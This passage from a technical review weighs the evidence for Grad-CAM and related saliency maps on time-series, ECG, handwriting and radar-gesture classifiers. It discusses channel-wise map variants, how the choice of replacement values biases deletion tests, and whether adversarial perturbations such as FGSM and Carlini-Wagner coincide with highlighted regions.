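**Keeping the channels apart.** The filters can slide along each channel separately, so that every feature map has one row per channel. The CAM formula then gives a value for each channel d and time t:

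Mᶜ(d, t) = Σₖ wₖᶜ Aᵏ(d, t)

Boniol and colleagues call this cCAM. *FG-SSA* (2023) does much the same with gradients and uses the maps to find signals the network hardly needs. Up to constant factors, the weight of the k-th feature map of signal s is αₛₖᶜ = Σₜ ∂yᶜ/∂Aₜˢᵏ, and the map for that signal is based on Σₖ αₛₖᶜ Aˢᵏ.

Separating the channels prevents the filters from detecting patterns that involve several of them. Across 23 datasets, it lowered the average accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 0.758 to 0.701. On a handwriting dataset with three channels and 26 classes, accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

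A two-dimensional network does not guarantee that the Grad-CAM map will distinguish between channels. Pe and colleagues tested one on twelve-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs), and its map gave all the leads equal values because of the shape of the network's filters.

*Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* compares three ways to feed twelve leads of 200 time steps each to a network: as one signal of 2,400 steps, as twelve channels, and as an image of 200 by 12. The researchers used only the image version for explanations, because it gave values for each lead. In these explanations, lead V2 was the most important. An earlier study had found that the signals vary most in that lead, but both studies used the same simulated recordings, based on one healthy person's heart, so their agreement is not independent evidence about patients.

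**Shuffling the channels.** dCAM, the method that Boniol and colleagues propose, lets the filters combine channels but varies their order. The network receives several arrangements of the channels at once, and the CAM has one row per arrangement. The software then shuffles the channels (100 times in their experiments) and records the CAM values for every position p that channel d occupies. With m(d, p, t) as the average of these values, the map is

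dCAM(d, t) = Varₚ[m(d, p, t)] × μ(t)

Varₚ is the variance across positions, and μ(t) is proportional to the average over all channels and positions. Suppose channel 1 has the averages 1, 7 and 1 in three positions, and channel 2 has 3, 3 and 3. Both have a mean of 3, but the variances are 8 and 0, so only channel 1 is highlighted. The method uses the variance because moving an irrelevant channel should make no difference. However, the variance has no sign, so it can't show whether a channel supported the class or counted against it.

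**Guided Grad-CAM** multiplies the Grad-CAM map Lᶜ(t) by R(d, t), the value that guided backpropagation gives for each channel d and time step t. *Explaining, Analyzing, and Probing Representations of Self-Supervised Learning Models* (2023) uses this product to rank the channels of motion sensors. If the network mixes the channels in its first layer, all the information about channels comes from guided backpropagation, whose output barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised image networks. The study also blocks whole groups of channels, such as every accelerometer channel, which is a more direct way to test whether a network depends on them.

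### Planted patterns

Boniol and colleagues tested several of these maps on artificial signals. They planted short patterns in two randomly chosen channels, so they knew where the evidence was. In the easier version, the presence of the patterns was enough to identify the class. In the harder version, both classes contained patterns, and the class depended on whether two of them occurred at the same time.

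They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve. A map scores 1 if every planted point has a higher value than every other point. Random values score close to 0 because the planted points are a tiny part of the signal. They computed Grad-CAM on MTEX-CNN, a network that processes the channels separately before combining them. The table shows results for signals built from one of their source datasets, measurements of star brightness.

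| Version and number of channels | Accuracy of MTEX-CNN | Grad-CAM | CAM | cCAM | dCAM (ResNet) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 10 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Easier, 40 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.008 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| Easier, 100 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Harder, 10 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.021 |
| Harder, 40 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

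Only the first two rows are a fair test of Grad-CAM. In the other rows, MTEX-CNN did little better than guessing between the two classes, so it had learned hardly anything that a map could show. In the first two rows, Grad-CAM did far better than random values but much worse than cCAM. The Grad-CAM and cCAM maps come from different networks, which may explain part of the gap between them.

CAM's score of 0.07 is low partly because CAM gives all ten channels the same value at any moment, when usually no more than one of them contains a pattern. Even with perfect timing, it could score only about 0.1.

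### Gravitational waves and heartbeats

For real recordings, nobody can look up the right answer, and most studies simply check whether the maps make sense to an expert.

Sasaoka, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Detecting Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescences*, trained a one-dimensional ResNet to classify four-second recordings from three detectors as noise or one of three kinds of merger: two black holes, a neutron star and a black hole, or two neutron stars. They added simulated signals to real detector noise. Accuracy exceeded 90% at signal-to-noise ratios above 13.

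The researchers show one Grad-CAM map per class. The map for two black holes peaks around the merger. The peak comes earlier for a neutron star and a black hole, and earlier still for two neutron stars. This order makes physical sense because lighter pairs produce longer signals, with more of the evidence before the merger. The map for noise is almost flat.

However, four maps are very few for a test set of 544,000 samples. The merger also always fell in the last 0.1 seconds of the recording, so the network could have learned to treat the end of the window differently. The network ends in two fully connected layers, and if those receive the feature maps without pooling, averaging the gradients would hide such an effect. A simple check would be to move the merger to another part of the window, but the study doesn't report one.

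ECG studies, too, often rely on heat maps that look plausible. *HeartBeatAI* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM highlights the broad, abnormal spikes of premature heartbeats, but acknowledges that the overlap with cardiologists' annotations has not yet been measured. *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026) shows maps for two heartbeats. One map concentrates on the QRS complex, the tall spike that appears when the heart's main chambers are activated. The study concludes that its network has learned to focus on clinically relevant parts of the signal.

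Two heartbeats are too few to establish that, and a map may highlight the tallest part of a signal simply because it is tall. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, compared 13 gradient-based methods with medical guidelines, averaging the maps over many heartbeats. For poor blood supply to the heart muscle, the guidelines point to the ST segment, a low stretch after the spike. One widely used method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, put only 4.6% of its relevance there, compared with 38.1% for random values. For another method, Integrated Gradients, the average correlation between relevance and signal height was 0.69.

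Grad-CAM was not among the 13 methods, but it may well share the bias of those that followed the height of the signal most closely. Several of them multiply gradients by the input, and Grad-CAM multiplies averaged gradients by feature maps, in which a tall spike can easily produce large values. The study measures agreement with guidelines rather than faithfulness, so a faithful explanation of a network that relied on the spike would also score poorly.

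One ECG study includes Grad-CAM, but it uses drawings of heartbeats rather than the signals. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two ResNet-18 networks to detect a dangerously long QT interval, the time from the start of the spike to the end of the wave that follows it. One network received plain black-and-white drawings, and the other received drawings with the area under the curve coloured by risk.

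One study compared eight explanation methods on 125 at-risk heartbeats from 17 people with epilepsy. To measure faithfulness, the researchers altered the regions that each map marked as important and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. With the coloured drawings, the median fall was 0.003 for Grad-CAM, 0.818 for occlusion and between 0.517 and 0.628 for the other six methods. Grad-CAM's median was also 0.003 at a follow-up visit.

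Its stability, by contrast, was 0.999, so small changes to the drawing hardly affected the map. That score is weak evidence of a good map, since a map that never changed would score 1. The researchers attribute the lack of faithfulness to the coarse grid. For images of this size, a standard ResNet-18 has a 7 × 7 grid with cells 32 pixels wide, while the curve is a thin line. This explanation is consistent with the poor results on wafer maps.

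The faithfulness measure also has problems. Guided backpropagation scored 0.617, although its maps depend very little on what a network has learned. Scores rose steeply with predicted risk, so they partly reflect how confident the network was. The result is a good reason to test Grad-CAM on drawn heartbeats before trusting it, but a one-dimensional network with finer cells might give better maps.

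*X-Beat* (2026), which also uses ECG images, reports a randomisation check. The maps from the trained network and a randomised one had an average correlation of −0.038, so training clearly changed the maps. As with photographs, passing this check doesn't show that the maps are right.

### What to put in place of a missing stretch

A deletion test on a signal has to replace the removed stretch with something, because cutting it out would shift everything after it. The replacement can itself be evidence for a class.

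For example, the "step up" network from the background section gives the readings 1, 1, 1, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1, 1 a class score of 1.5. Replacing the four 7s with zeros removes the old step but creates a new one, from 0 back up to 1, so the score is still 0.25. Replacing them with the signal's mean, 3.4, leaves a smaller step in the original place and a score of 0.6. Only replacing them with 1s brings the score to 0, and choosing 1 requires knowing what pattern the network detects.

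Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, studied this problem on four standard datasets with two kinds of convolutional network. They tested five explanation methods (not including Grad-CAM) and six ways to replace time points, along with a range of constant values. For each signal, they replaced up to half of the points, 2% at a time, once starting with the most salient points and once with the least salient. The degradation score is the average difference between the two probability curves:

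DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (PLᵢ − PMᵢ)

Here m is the number of steps, PLᵢ is the class probability after i steps when starting with the least salient points, and PMᵢ is the class probability after i steps when starting with the most salient points. A good map scores well above 0. A negative score suggests that the map ranks the points backwards.

To see whether a good average hides a bad class, they subtract a penalty. With two classes, the adjusted score is

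DS_c = mean DS − ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

where DS₁ and DS₀ are the average scores of the two classes. If both classes have the same number of signals, this is simply the score of the worse class.

On FordA, a dataset with two classes and 500 time steps per signal, occlusion maps for the InceptionTime network scored 0.205 on average when zeros replaced the removed points. The adjusted score was −0.001, so one class scored about 0.41 and the other about zero, although the method, network and replacement were the same.

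Baer and colleagues think the networks had learned to associate certain replacement values with a class. If a network treats a flat line as a sign of class 0, flattening part of a class 0 signal only strengthens its prediction, however good the map is. The same could happen if the network predicts class 0 when it finds no evidence for class 1.

The choice of replacement values can even reverse the verdict on a method. On Wafer, a dataset of sensor readings from chip production, the occlusion maps for InceptionTime scored 0.278 with zeros and −0.204 with random noise. Someone who tried only one of these would have judged the maps either fairly good or worse than useless.

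Researchers have tried several ways around this. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, use 16 replacement strategies, some for single points and some for stretches covering a tenth of the signal. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2024), in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, move the points of a heartbeat towards a typical heartbeat of the same or the opposite class, and find that this separates good explanations from bad ones more clearly. The altered signal stays realistic, but moving it towards the opposite class removes evidence for the original class and also adds evidence for the opposite one.

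*GRAIL* (2026) scores each method twice, once with a neutral replacement that need not look like a real signal and once with a newly generated stretch that does. Like the other replacement studies described here, it does not test Grad-CAM. Scores for other methods vary so much with the replacement that a single deletion score for a Grad-CAM map over time would be hard to interpret.

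## What the maps show in handwriting models

Researchers use Grad-CAM on scanned signatures, characters and drawings much as they do on photographs. They typically show a few heat maps, point out that the colour falls on the strokes, and conclude that the network relies on the writing rather than the background. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a clean page almost nothing varies except the ink.

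### Heat on the strokes

*Signature Verification using ResNet-based Custom CNN, Advanced Augmentation, and Explainable AIs* (Chaudhary, Aryal and Shakya, 2026) trains a separate network for each of ten people in UTSig, a collection of Persian signatures, to tell genuine signatures from forgeries. On average, the networks were right 83.55% of the time and accepted 14.92% of the forgeries. The paper shows one Grad-CAM map, computed at the final convolutional layer, which is brightest on a loop at the upper left and a stroke at the lower left. The researchers conclude that the network focuses on meaningful strokes rather than background noise.

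However, their preprocessing had already removed most of the noise. It separated the ink from the paper and inverted the image, so the background should have been almost uniformly black when it reached the network.

A network could also learn a shortcut from the strokes themselves. To get more training images, the researchers warped signatures to imitate forgeries. They also thickened or thinned the strokes of genuine signatures, which raised the number of genuine images per writer from 27 to 81. A network could learn to associate unusually thick or thin strokes with genuine signatures, and its map would still highlight the ink.

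*Multi-Head Attention based interaction-aware architecture for Bangla Handwritten Character Recognition* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from two maps that highlight curves, crossings and the matra, the horizontal line along the top of many Bangla letters. Its description of the maps doesn't name the layer they come from, so readers can't tell how coarse they are. Many letters share the matra, so a highlight there could narrow down the possible letters but not identify the right one.

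A heat map can change considerably depending on the layer chosen. *Multiscale Feature Learning Using Co-Tuplet Loss for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (2023) maps two layers of one network, using two genuine signatures and their forgeries. The layer in the whole-signature branch responds to outlines and the arrangement of strokes, while the layer in the regional branch responds to local details. The paper concludes that the branches capture complementary information. That may be true, but the maps might differ simply because the branches divide up the image differently.

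*CNN-based Image Models Verify a Hypothesis that The Writers of Cuneiform Texts* (2025) applies Grad-CAM and two related methods to VGG19 networks, using ten image crops per class, to find out which features of the signs and their backgrounds the networks use. It takes the maps at layer features.36. In PyTorch's standard VGG19, this is the last pooling layer, which has 7 × 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, compared with 14 × 14 in the last convolutional layer just before it.

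Screening for Parkinson's disease is another possible use, since the disease affects how people write and draw. Razaq, Ramzan and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning Framework for Early Parkinson's Disease Detection*, note that few studies in this field use Grad-CAM or other explanation methods. One of the few, *Comparison of CNN-Learned vs. Handcrafted Features for Detection of Parkinson's Disease Dysgraphia* (2022), found that the important pixels lay along the outer curve in drawings of spirals and clustered around sharp bends in written sentences. The study suggests that the hand needs the most control in these places.

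Wijethunge, Dissanayake and Weerasinghe (2026), in *Decoding Parkinsonian Tremor*, offer some indirect support. They trained models on 20 measurements from each of 116 spirals, without a convolutional network or a heat map. The most important measurement was how abruptly the radius of the outer turn changed from one angle to the next, which is a sign of tremor. But a convolutional network whose heat map is bright on the outer turn could be using the size of the spiral, which that turn also determines, rather than tremor.

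### Bright areas with no ink

Pen strokes are much thinner than the cells of a typical Grad-CAM map. A straight stroke 4 pixels wide that crosses a cell 32 pixels wide fills one eighth of it, and the rest is blank paper. Interpolation spreads the colour further: if one cell has the value 1 and its neighbours have 0, the highlight is 64 pixels wide, 16 times the width of the stroke, and fades towards its edges.

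So a bright blank area may be only blur, or it may reflect real evidence, such as the gap inside a loop. The middle of an "o" contains no ink, but the receptive field of a cell there can cover the whole ring. A filter that responds to closed rings would help the network tell "o" from "c", and it would respond most strongly over the blank centre.

The spacing between a spiral's turns can also be evidence. Wijethunge and colleagues measure the distance from the spiral's centre to each of its first three turns, every 5 degrees, and subtract neighbouring distances to get the gaps between turns. If two turns are 40 and 60 pixels from the centre in one direction but 40 and 52 in another, the gap shrinks from 20 pixels to 12. The researchers treat irregular gaps as one sign of poor motor control. A convolutional network could use the same sign, in which case heat between the turns would be correct.

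A network may even use the absence of marks as evidence. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of dyslexia, uses images of where people's eyes rested as they read, rather than images of handwriting. Its Grad-CAM maps, from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, highlighted small regions when the network predicted dyslexia and spread over the white space when it did not. Perhaps the network predicts "not dyslexic" when it finds no signs of dyslexia. A handwriting network might do the same for "healthy", since the absence of tremor has no particular location. However, the spread could also come from normalisation, which can make a weak, even response look strong.

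Grad-CAM may assign some heat to blank paper simply because it is white. In an ordinary scan, the paper has the highest pixel values and the ink the lowest. The theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests that brightness alone can raise salience in a small random network. This may not hold for a trained handwriting network, but it is a reason to check, before comparing maps, whether researchers inverted their images.

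The usual deletion test can't distinguish these explanations, because painting blank paper white changes nothing. Moving a stroke a few pixels without changing its shape would test for spacing, and cutting a small opening in a loop would test for closure. If neither edit changes the class score much, blur becomes the more likely explanation.

### Drawing a map over time onto a character

For online handwriting, Grad-CAM gives a salience to each time step rather than to each place on the page. To draw the map onto the character, software colours the pen position (xₛ, yₛ) at each time step s by its salience Lₛ. It can then colour the line between two points by the average of their values. This colours only the written line, so the map blurs along it instead of across the page. In the earlier example network, each cell of the third convolution depended on up to 18 time steps, more than a third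 of a 50-point character, so a highlight on the crossbar of a "t" could come partly from the end of the stem.

The pen can also pass over the same spot twice. To write an "n", many people draw the stem downwards, retrace it upwards and draw the arch. Suppose the pen passes the middle of the stem at step 8, where the salience is 0.2, and again at step 16, where it is 0.9. If the software draws the points in order, the second covers the first and the stem looks important, but in reverse order the stem looks unimportant. The average, 0.55, describes neither pass. It is safer to plot the salience against time next to the character, or to shift the second pass slightly to one side.

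Writing speed also distorts how the heat map looks. Tablets usually record the pen's position at regular intervals, so slow writing leaves points close together. Ten points around a tight corner might cover 2 millimetres, while ten along a quick, straight stroke cover 20. Even if all twenty points have the same salience, the highlight on the straight stroke is ten times as long and looks more important.

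The spacing of the points can be evidence, particularly in screening for Parkinson's disease, which slows movement. A bright corner could mean that the network uses the corner's shape or the slow movement there. Respacing the points along the same line would help separate the two, because it changes the speed but not the shape. In some datasets, software has already respaced every character, so dense points no longer indicate slow writing.

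In online handwriting data, a pen lift can be highlighted much as a blank area can be in an image. When strokes are joined into one sequence, as in the Chinese characters of Tamura and colleagues, salience may be high on both sides of a pen lift. A solid coloured line across the gap would show a stroke the writer never drew, and no line would hide where the evidence might be, so a dashed line is better.

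Researchers can also encode the pen's movement in an image before training. *Deep learning analysis of figure copying tasks* converts 82 spiral drawings, from 56 people with Parkinson's disease and 26 without, into images that show time, pressure or pen angle. A Grad-CAM map for a network trained on such images would again have coarse cells over the page. A bright patch on the map for a pressure image could mean that the network used the pressure there or only the shape of the line.

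### Removing the stroke

One can test whether a network uses a stroke by erasing the stroke and measuring how far the class score falls. Erasing is more natural with handwriting than with photographs, because a missing stroke would leave white paper.

The test should also erase a dim stroke of the same length, because a lower score after erasing the brightest stroke isn't enough to confirm the map. Suppose the class score is 6. If erasing the brightest stroke lowers it to 5.5 and erasing the dim one lowers it to 2, the network depends much more on the dim one. For online handwriting, the software can erase a stroke by replacing it with the same number of points on a straight line between its ends. This keeps the rest of the character at the same time steps, although the new line may make the character look like a different letter.

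Few studies of handwriting models do this. The four Grad-CAM studies above support their readings with example maps rather than removal tests. The most informative test is in Pundy, Peer and Kleber (2025), *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification*, which tests a method very close to Grad-CAM but doesn't use that name.

Their networks identify writers by comparing two images of handwriting. Each network averages its last feature maps and computes a similarity from these averages:

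S = (1/N) Σₖ Āᵏ(q) Āᵏ(r)

Here Āᵏ(q) and Āᵏ(r) are the averages of the k-th feature map for images q and r, and N normalises the result. If N stays fixed, adding 1 to any cell of q's k-th feature map raises S in proportion to Āᵏ(r), so Grad-CAM would weight channel k by Āᵏ(r), apart from a constant factor. The coarse maps in the study use these weights. The researchers compared these maps with fine maps, which give each pixel its own gradient.

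Their deletion and insertion tests removed or restored only ink pixels on white paper and measured how similar the image was to the original. The table shows the percentage of image snippets on which each kind of map beat a random pixel order. Each range covers three collections of scanned pages.

| Network | Deletion: fine | Deletion: coarse | Insertion: fine | Insertion: coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
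| ResNet-18 | 82.3–97.2 | 8.0–25.6 | 95.3–100.0 | 97.7–99.9 |
| ResNet-20 | 12.9–15.6 | 7.2–22.8 | 95.0–99.6 | 99.8–100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.3–72.0 | 7.3–21.4 | 89.3–99.7 | 98.8–99.8 |

The coarse maps almost always scored better on insertion and usually scored worse on deletion. Pundy and colleagues suggest that removing a whole area leaves the network enough intact writing elsewhere to recognise the writer. As with the plant photographs, the result may depend on the shape of the removed area as much as on its location. Shape could also explain the insertion results, since a few complete letters probably give the network more information than scattered dots.

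Coarse cells can't fully explain the poor deletion results. ResNet-20 has much larger feature maps than ResNet-18, and its highlights were small enough to assign to single characters, whereas ResNet-18's sometimes covered several. But ResNet-20's coarse maps did no better than ResNet-18's in the deletion test, and even its fine maps usually did worse than a random deletion order.

Yoldar, Eryiğit and Cantürk (2025), in *Explainable AI in signature forgery detection*, compared several explanation methods on the CEDAR signature collection, using an insertion test and a forensic examiner's judgement. Integrated Gradients agreed best with the regions the examiner had marked (0.807 out of 1) and had the best insertion score (0.86). Its lead on both measures is encouraging, but only the insertion score tests the network.

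Tehsin, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *CausaOne-sign*, come closer to removing individual strokes. They reduce each signature to a graph of 50 to 150 keypoints, which mark where strokes end or meet. Their software removes one keypoint at a time, along with its connections, and records the change in the class probability:

effect of keypoint k = p(y | G) − p(y | G without k)

Here G is the graph and y is the class. A positive value means the keypoint supported the class, and a negative value means it counted against the class. The value directly measures the effect of removing a keypoint, but a keypoint is only part of a stroke. As with occlusion maps, two loops can both look unimportant if either is enough to identify the signer. Removing whole strokes, and then pairs of strokes, would reveal more of what the network depends on.

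## Whether adversarial perturbations fall where the map is high

An adversarial attack makes many small changes to an input, which an algorithm chooses for their effect on the network. If Grad-CAM maps show what a network depends on, attacks should mostly change the places where the map is high. A study of hand gestures recorded by radar found this kind of agreement. How strongly such agreement supports the maps depends partly on the attack, because some attacks change every part of the input about equally.

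### How attacks distribute their changes

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the simplest attacks. It uses the training loss ℓ, which is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. The attack computes the gradient of this loss for every value of the input x, then moves each value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, write it as

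x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y))

This version is untargeted, so any wrong class counts as a success. A targeted attack picks the wrong class in advance and lowers the loss for that class instead. The basic iterative method (BIM) does this in many small steps of size α:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(xₙ, c)))

Here c is the target class, and Clip keeps the values within the permitted range.

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient and discards its size. A reading with a gradient of 4 therefore moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.001, and a reading stays the same only if its gradient is exactly zero. The size of a single sign step does not show which parts of the input matter. After several steps, the total changes can differ in size because some gradients change sign and clipping stops some values early.

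The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change δ that still produces the target class:

minimise ‖δ‖² + a × max(maxᵢ≠c yⁱ(x + δ) − yᶜ(x + δ), −κ)

The first term is the sum of the squared changes. The second compares the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. The constant a sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a signal has four readings, and the target class's score must rise by 2.2 relative to the correct class's score. Assume the gradient of the target score minus the correct score is constant at (4, −2, 1, 1). A sign step needs ε = 0.275 and changes the readings by (0.275, −0.275, 0.275, 0.275). The change that achieves the same gain with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which is proportional to the gradient. The first reading accounts for 73% of its sum of squares, compared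 with 25% for the sign step.

A penalty on the total size of a perturbation allows an attack to concentrate its changes but doesn't force it to. In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) divided a photograph of an ostrich into regions of 13 × 13 pixels and used two attacks to get it classified as a "unicycle". The Carlini-Wagner attack changed almost every region, by differing amounts. Their own attack adds a penalty that favours leaving whole regions untouched, and its changes formed a pattern resembling a unicycle's frame.

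Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, show that the equal steps of FGSM look like square waves added to the signal, while steps proportional to the gradient vary in size along it. Their attack first finds the stretch of the signal that best separates the classes, then makes the changes elsewhere only a tenth as strong. Overlap between the perturbations and the informative part of the signal can't count as a finding for an attack like this, because the attack is designed to produce it.

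### What an attack and a map have in common

Attacks and Grad-CAM maps both use gradients of the same network. The gradient that an attack needs at reading s passes through the feature maps:

∂yᶜ/∂xₛ = Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yᶜ/∂Aᵢᵏ) × (∂Aᵢᵏ/∂xₛ)

The first factor is a cell's effect on the class score, and the second is the reading's effect on that cell. Grad-CAM averages the first factor over each feature map and multiplies the average by the cell's value, Aᵢᵏ, rather than by the second factor. Since both calculations use the first factor, we should expect some agreement even if the map is a poor explanation.

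Quiet stretches of a signal add to this. If a cell's input to a ReLU is well below zero, the cell outputs zero and contributes nothing to the heat map. A small change to the signal leaves that output at zero, so no gradient passes through the cell to the attack either. Where most feature maps are zero, both the heat map and the perturbation tend to be weak.

Adversarial perturbations may also not fall where the map is high. A cell can have a high value that barely changes when the input changes slightly, so it is bright in the map but of little use to an attacker. A targeted attack also depends on at least two class scores, while a Grad-CAM map is normally computed from one.

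### The radar gestures

*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that recognise gestures from radar. Each radar frame is a small picture with distance on one axis and velocity on the other. The dataset has 2,347 recordings of nine people making six gestures: drumming, shaking, swiping left, swiping right, thumb up and thumb down.

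Every input has 50 frames of 80 × 126 values. The researchers cut longer recordings to their middle 50 frames and padded shorter ones at the end with copies of a median frame computed from the whole dataset. A swipe to the left lasts 1.60 seconds on average and shaking lasts 3.03 seconds, so swipes usually get much more padding.

They trained three kinds of network: a small three-dimensional convolutional network, a larger ResNeXt and a convolutional network with a recurrent layer on top. No one in the test recordings appeared in the training data. Test accuracies were 74%, 72% and 67%.

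The researchers noticed that the Carlini-Wagner attack changed some frames much more than others, and suspected that these were the frames the network relied on. To check this, they took three measurements for each of the 50 frames:

- **Perturbation:** how much the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the frame.
- **Frame importance:** how much the score of the correct class changed when the median frame replaced this one frame.
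- **Grad-CAM magnitude:** how strong the map of the original recording was in this frame, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers plotted perturbation and Grad-CAM magnitude separately against frame importance. In both plots the curves rose and fell together. The padding frames at the end received much less perturbation than the gesture frames. The researchers call both correlations strong and conclude that Grad-CAM can be used to judge the relative importance of radar frames, and that adversarial attacks and interpretability are closely connected.

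The formula they print for Grad-CAM differs from the original. It applies the ReLU to the summed gradient of each feature map, where Selvaraju and colleagues apply it to the weighted sum of all the feature maps:

Σₖ ReLU(Σᵢ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵢᵏ) Aᵏ

Like the earlier variant that applies the ReLU to each weighted feature map, this version keeps evidence against the class from lowering the map, so the map follows the general level of activity more closely. The map could therefore agree more strongly with any measure that is high wherever there is movement. However, this version may just be a mistake in the notation.

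### What else could make the curves agree

The comparison between the map and frame importance is the more valuable of the two, because frame importance is measured by replacing frames, which doesn't involve gradients. The agreement between the map and frame importance therefore can't come from shared gradients, though much of it could be due to padding.

All three measurements are lower in the padding. Frame importance is zero for padded frames because replacing a median frame with a median frame changes nothing. The Grad-CAM map is probably weak there because nothing moves, and the attack changes these frames less. Any two measurements that are high during the gesture and low afterwards will correlate, even if they peak at different parts of the gesture.

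A recording might have 40 gesture frames and 10 padding frames. Suppose two measurements are zero in the padding, and during the gesture they are unrelated and both average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their correlation over all 50 frames is still 0.76. Computing the correlation from the gesture frames alone would avoid this problem, but the study reports no correlation coefficient of any kind.

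The curves also show the median across many recordings at each frame. If the map peaks at frame 10 and importance peaks at frame 30 in one recording, and the reverse happens in another, the combined curves are identical, with peaks at both frames, even though the map was wrong both times. Gestures that start and end at similar times also tend to give similar combined curves, whether or not the map is right for each recording.

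Results for single gestures would help, particularly for drumming and shaking, which often have little or no padding. Ozbulak and colleagues plot each gesture separately but don't quantify how closely the perturbations and maps agree. The plots also include only attacks that transferred, meaning they were computed on one small network and also fooled a second network of the same design, trained on data from other people. About 54% of Carlini-Wagner attacks transferred, and these may be the ones that changed features both networks used.

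The study never compares the perturbation directly with the map. It links each to frame importance, but two quantities can both correlate with a third without correlating with each other. If both correlations were 0.7, for example, the correlation between perturbation and map could still be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. The real curves look as if they would correlate, but largely because of the padding.

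The median frame is a sensible replacement because it appeared often in the training data, but it appeared there only after a gesture had ended. In the middle of a swipe it looks like a sudden stop, which might affect the class score whatever the original frame contained. Baer and colleagues studied this replacement problem.

Frame replacement can't detect whether a network relies on the amount of padding. Swipes are short and drumming is long, so a network could use the amount of padding to tell them apart. Swapping one padding frame for an identical one would give an importance of zero even if the network relied heavily on where the padding began.

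### Changing only the padding

A result in the same study limits what a low value in the map can mean. Ozbulak and colleagues designed an attack that changes only the padding, not the gesture frames. At each step, it follows the gradient of the target class's score, but only in the three padding frames it has changed least so far. This spreads out the changes, which otherwise piled up in a few frames and did not reliably alter the prediction.

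The table shows the white-box results. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the median perturbation size (the square root of the sum of squared changes).

| Network | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 3D network | 100%, 0.79 | 97%, 0.50 | 84%, 3.34 |
| ResNeXt | 100%, 0.19 | 99%, 0.17 | 74%, 3.07 |
| With recurrent layer | 100%, 0.26 | 84%, 0.30 | 78%, 4.47 |

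Altering frames in which nothing happens, and in which all three measurements are low, was enough to change most predictions. The success rates are more impressive because some recordings have no padding to alter.

The padding-only attack needed larger perturbations, nearly 7 times the size of Carlini-Wagner's for the small network and 18 times for the ResNeXt. This makes sense if the networks are less sensitive to padding frames than to the gesture but still respond to them. An attack that is penalized for every change will then mostly alter the gesture, while one restricted to the padding can still succeed with larger changes. The largest change to any single value was typically about 0.012, or three grey levels out of 255, so the altered padding is hard to see.

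A Grad-CAM map of the original recording could not have revealed this. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by feature maps, which describe what is already in the frame. An empty frame can therefore have low salience even if adding content to it would change the decision.

The attack is practical too, because an attacker can compute the padding once and reuse it. When the target was a network of the same design trained on other people's gestures, padding worked in 68% of cases for the small network and 51% for the ResNeXt. The Carlini-Wagner attack worked in 54% and 31%, but the researchers allowed it only one second per recording.

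(The BIM column also shows that sign attacks aren't perfectly even in practice. One step of 0.0015 in all 504,000 values would have a size of 1.06, more than any of the medians. Many values must have stayed the same, probably because of rounding and clipping.)

### Overlap measured on photographs

Studies of photographs have measured the overlap more directly. Xu and colleagues introduced an "interpretability score" in their 2018 paper:

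IS = ‖B ∘ δ‖ / ‖δ‖

B is 1 where the heat map exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ is elementwise multiplication. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies in the highlighted region.

A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), applied the score to 5,000 adversarial images from ImageNet. It compared four attacks using CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE. The attack that favours leaving regions untouched had the highest overlap, and the iterative sign attack had the lowest. The choice of heat-map method made little difference.

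The highlighted region was always the top 30% of the map, so an even perturbation would score √0.3, or about 0.55, without any relationship to the map. A score only slightly above 0.55 is therefore close to no agreement. The overlap also changed with the attack while the heat-map method stayed the same, so the score measures the attack's penalty as much as the quality of the map.

Other sparse attacks give similar results. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) compares an attack that limits the number of changed pixels with one that limits the number of changed groups of pixels. In five of six examples, the grouped changes covered the parts of the object that CAM maps marked as most discriminative. Individually changed pixels sometimes fell outside the object, because the algorithm found pixels there that were more useful for the attack.

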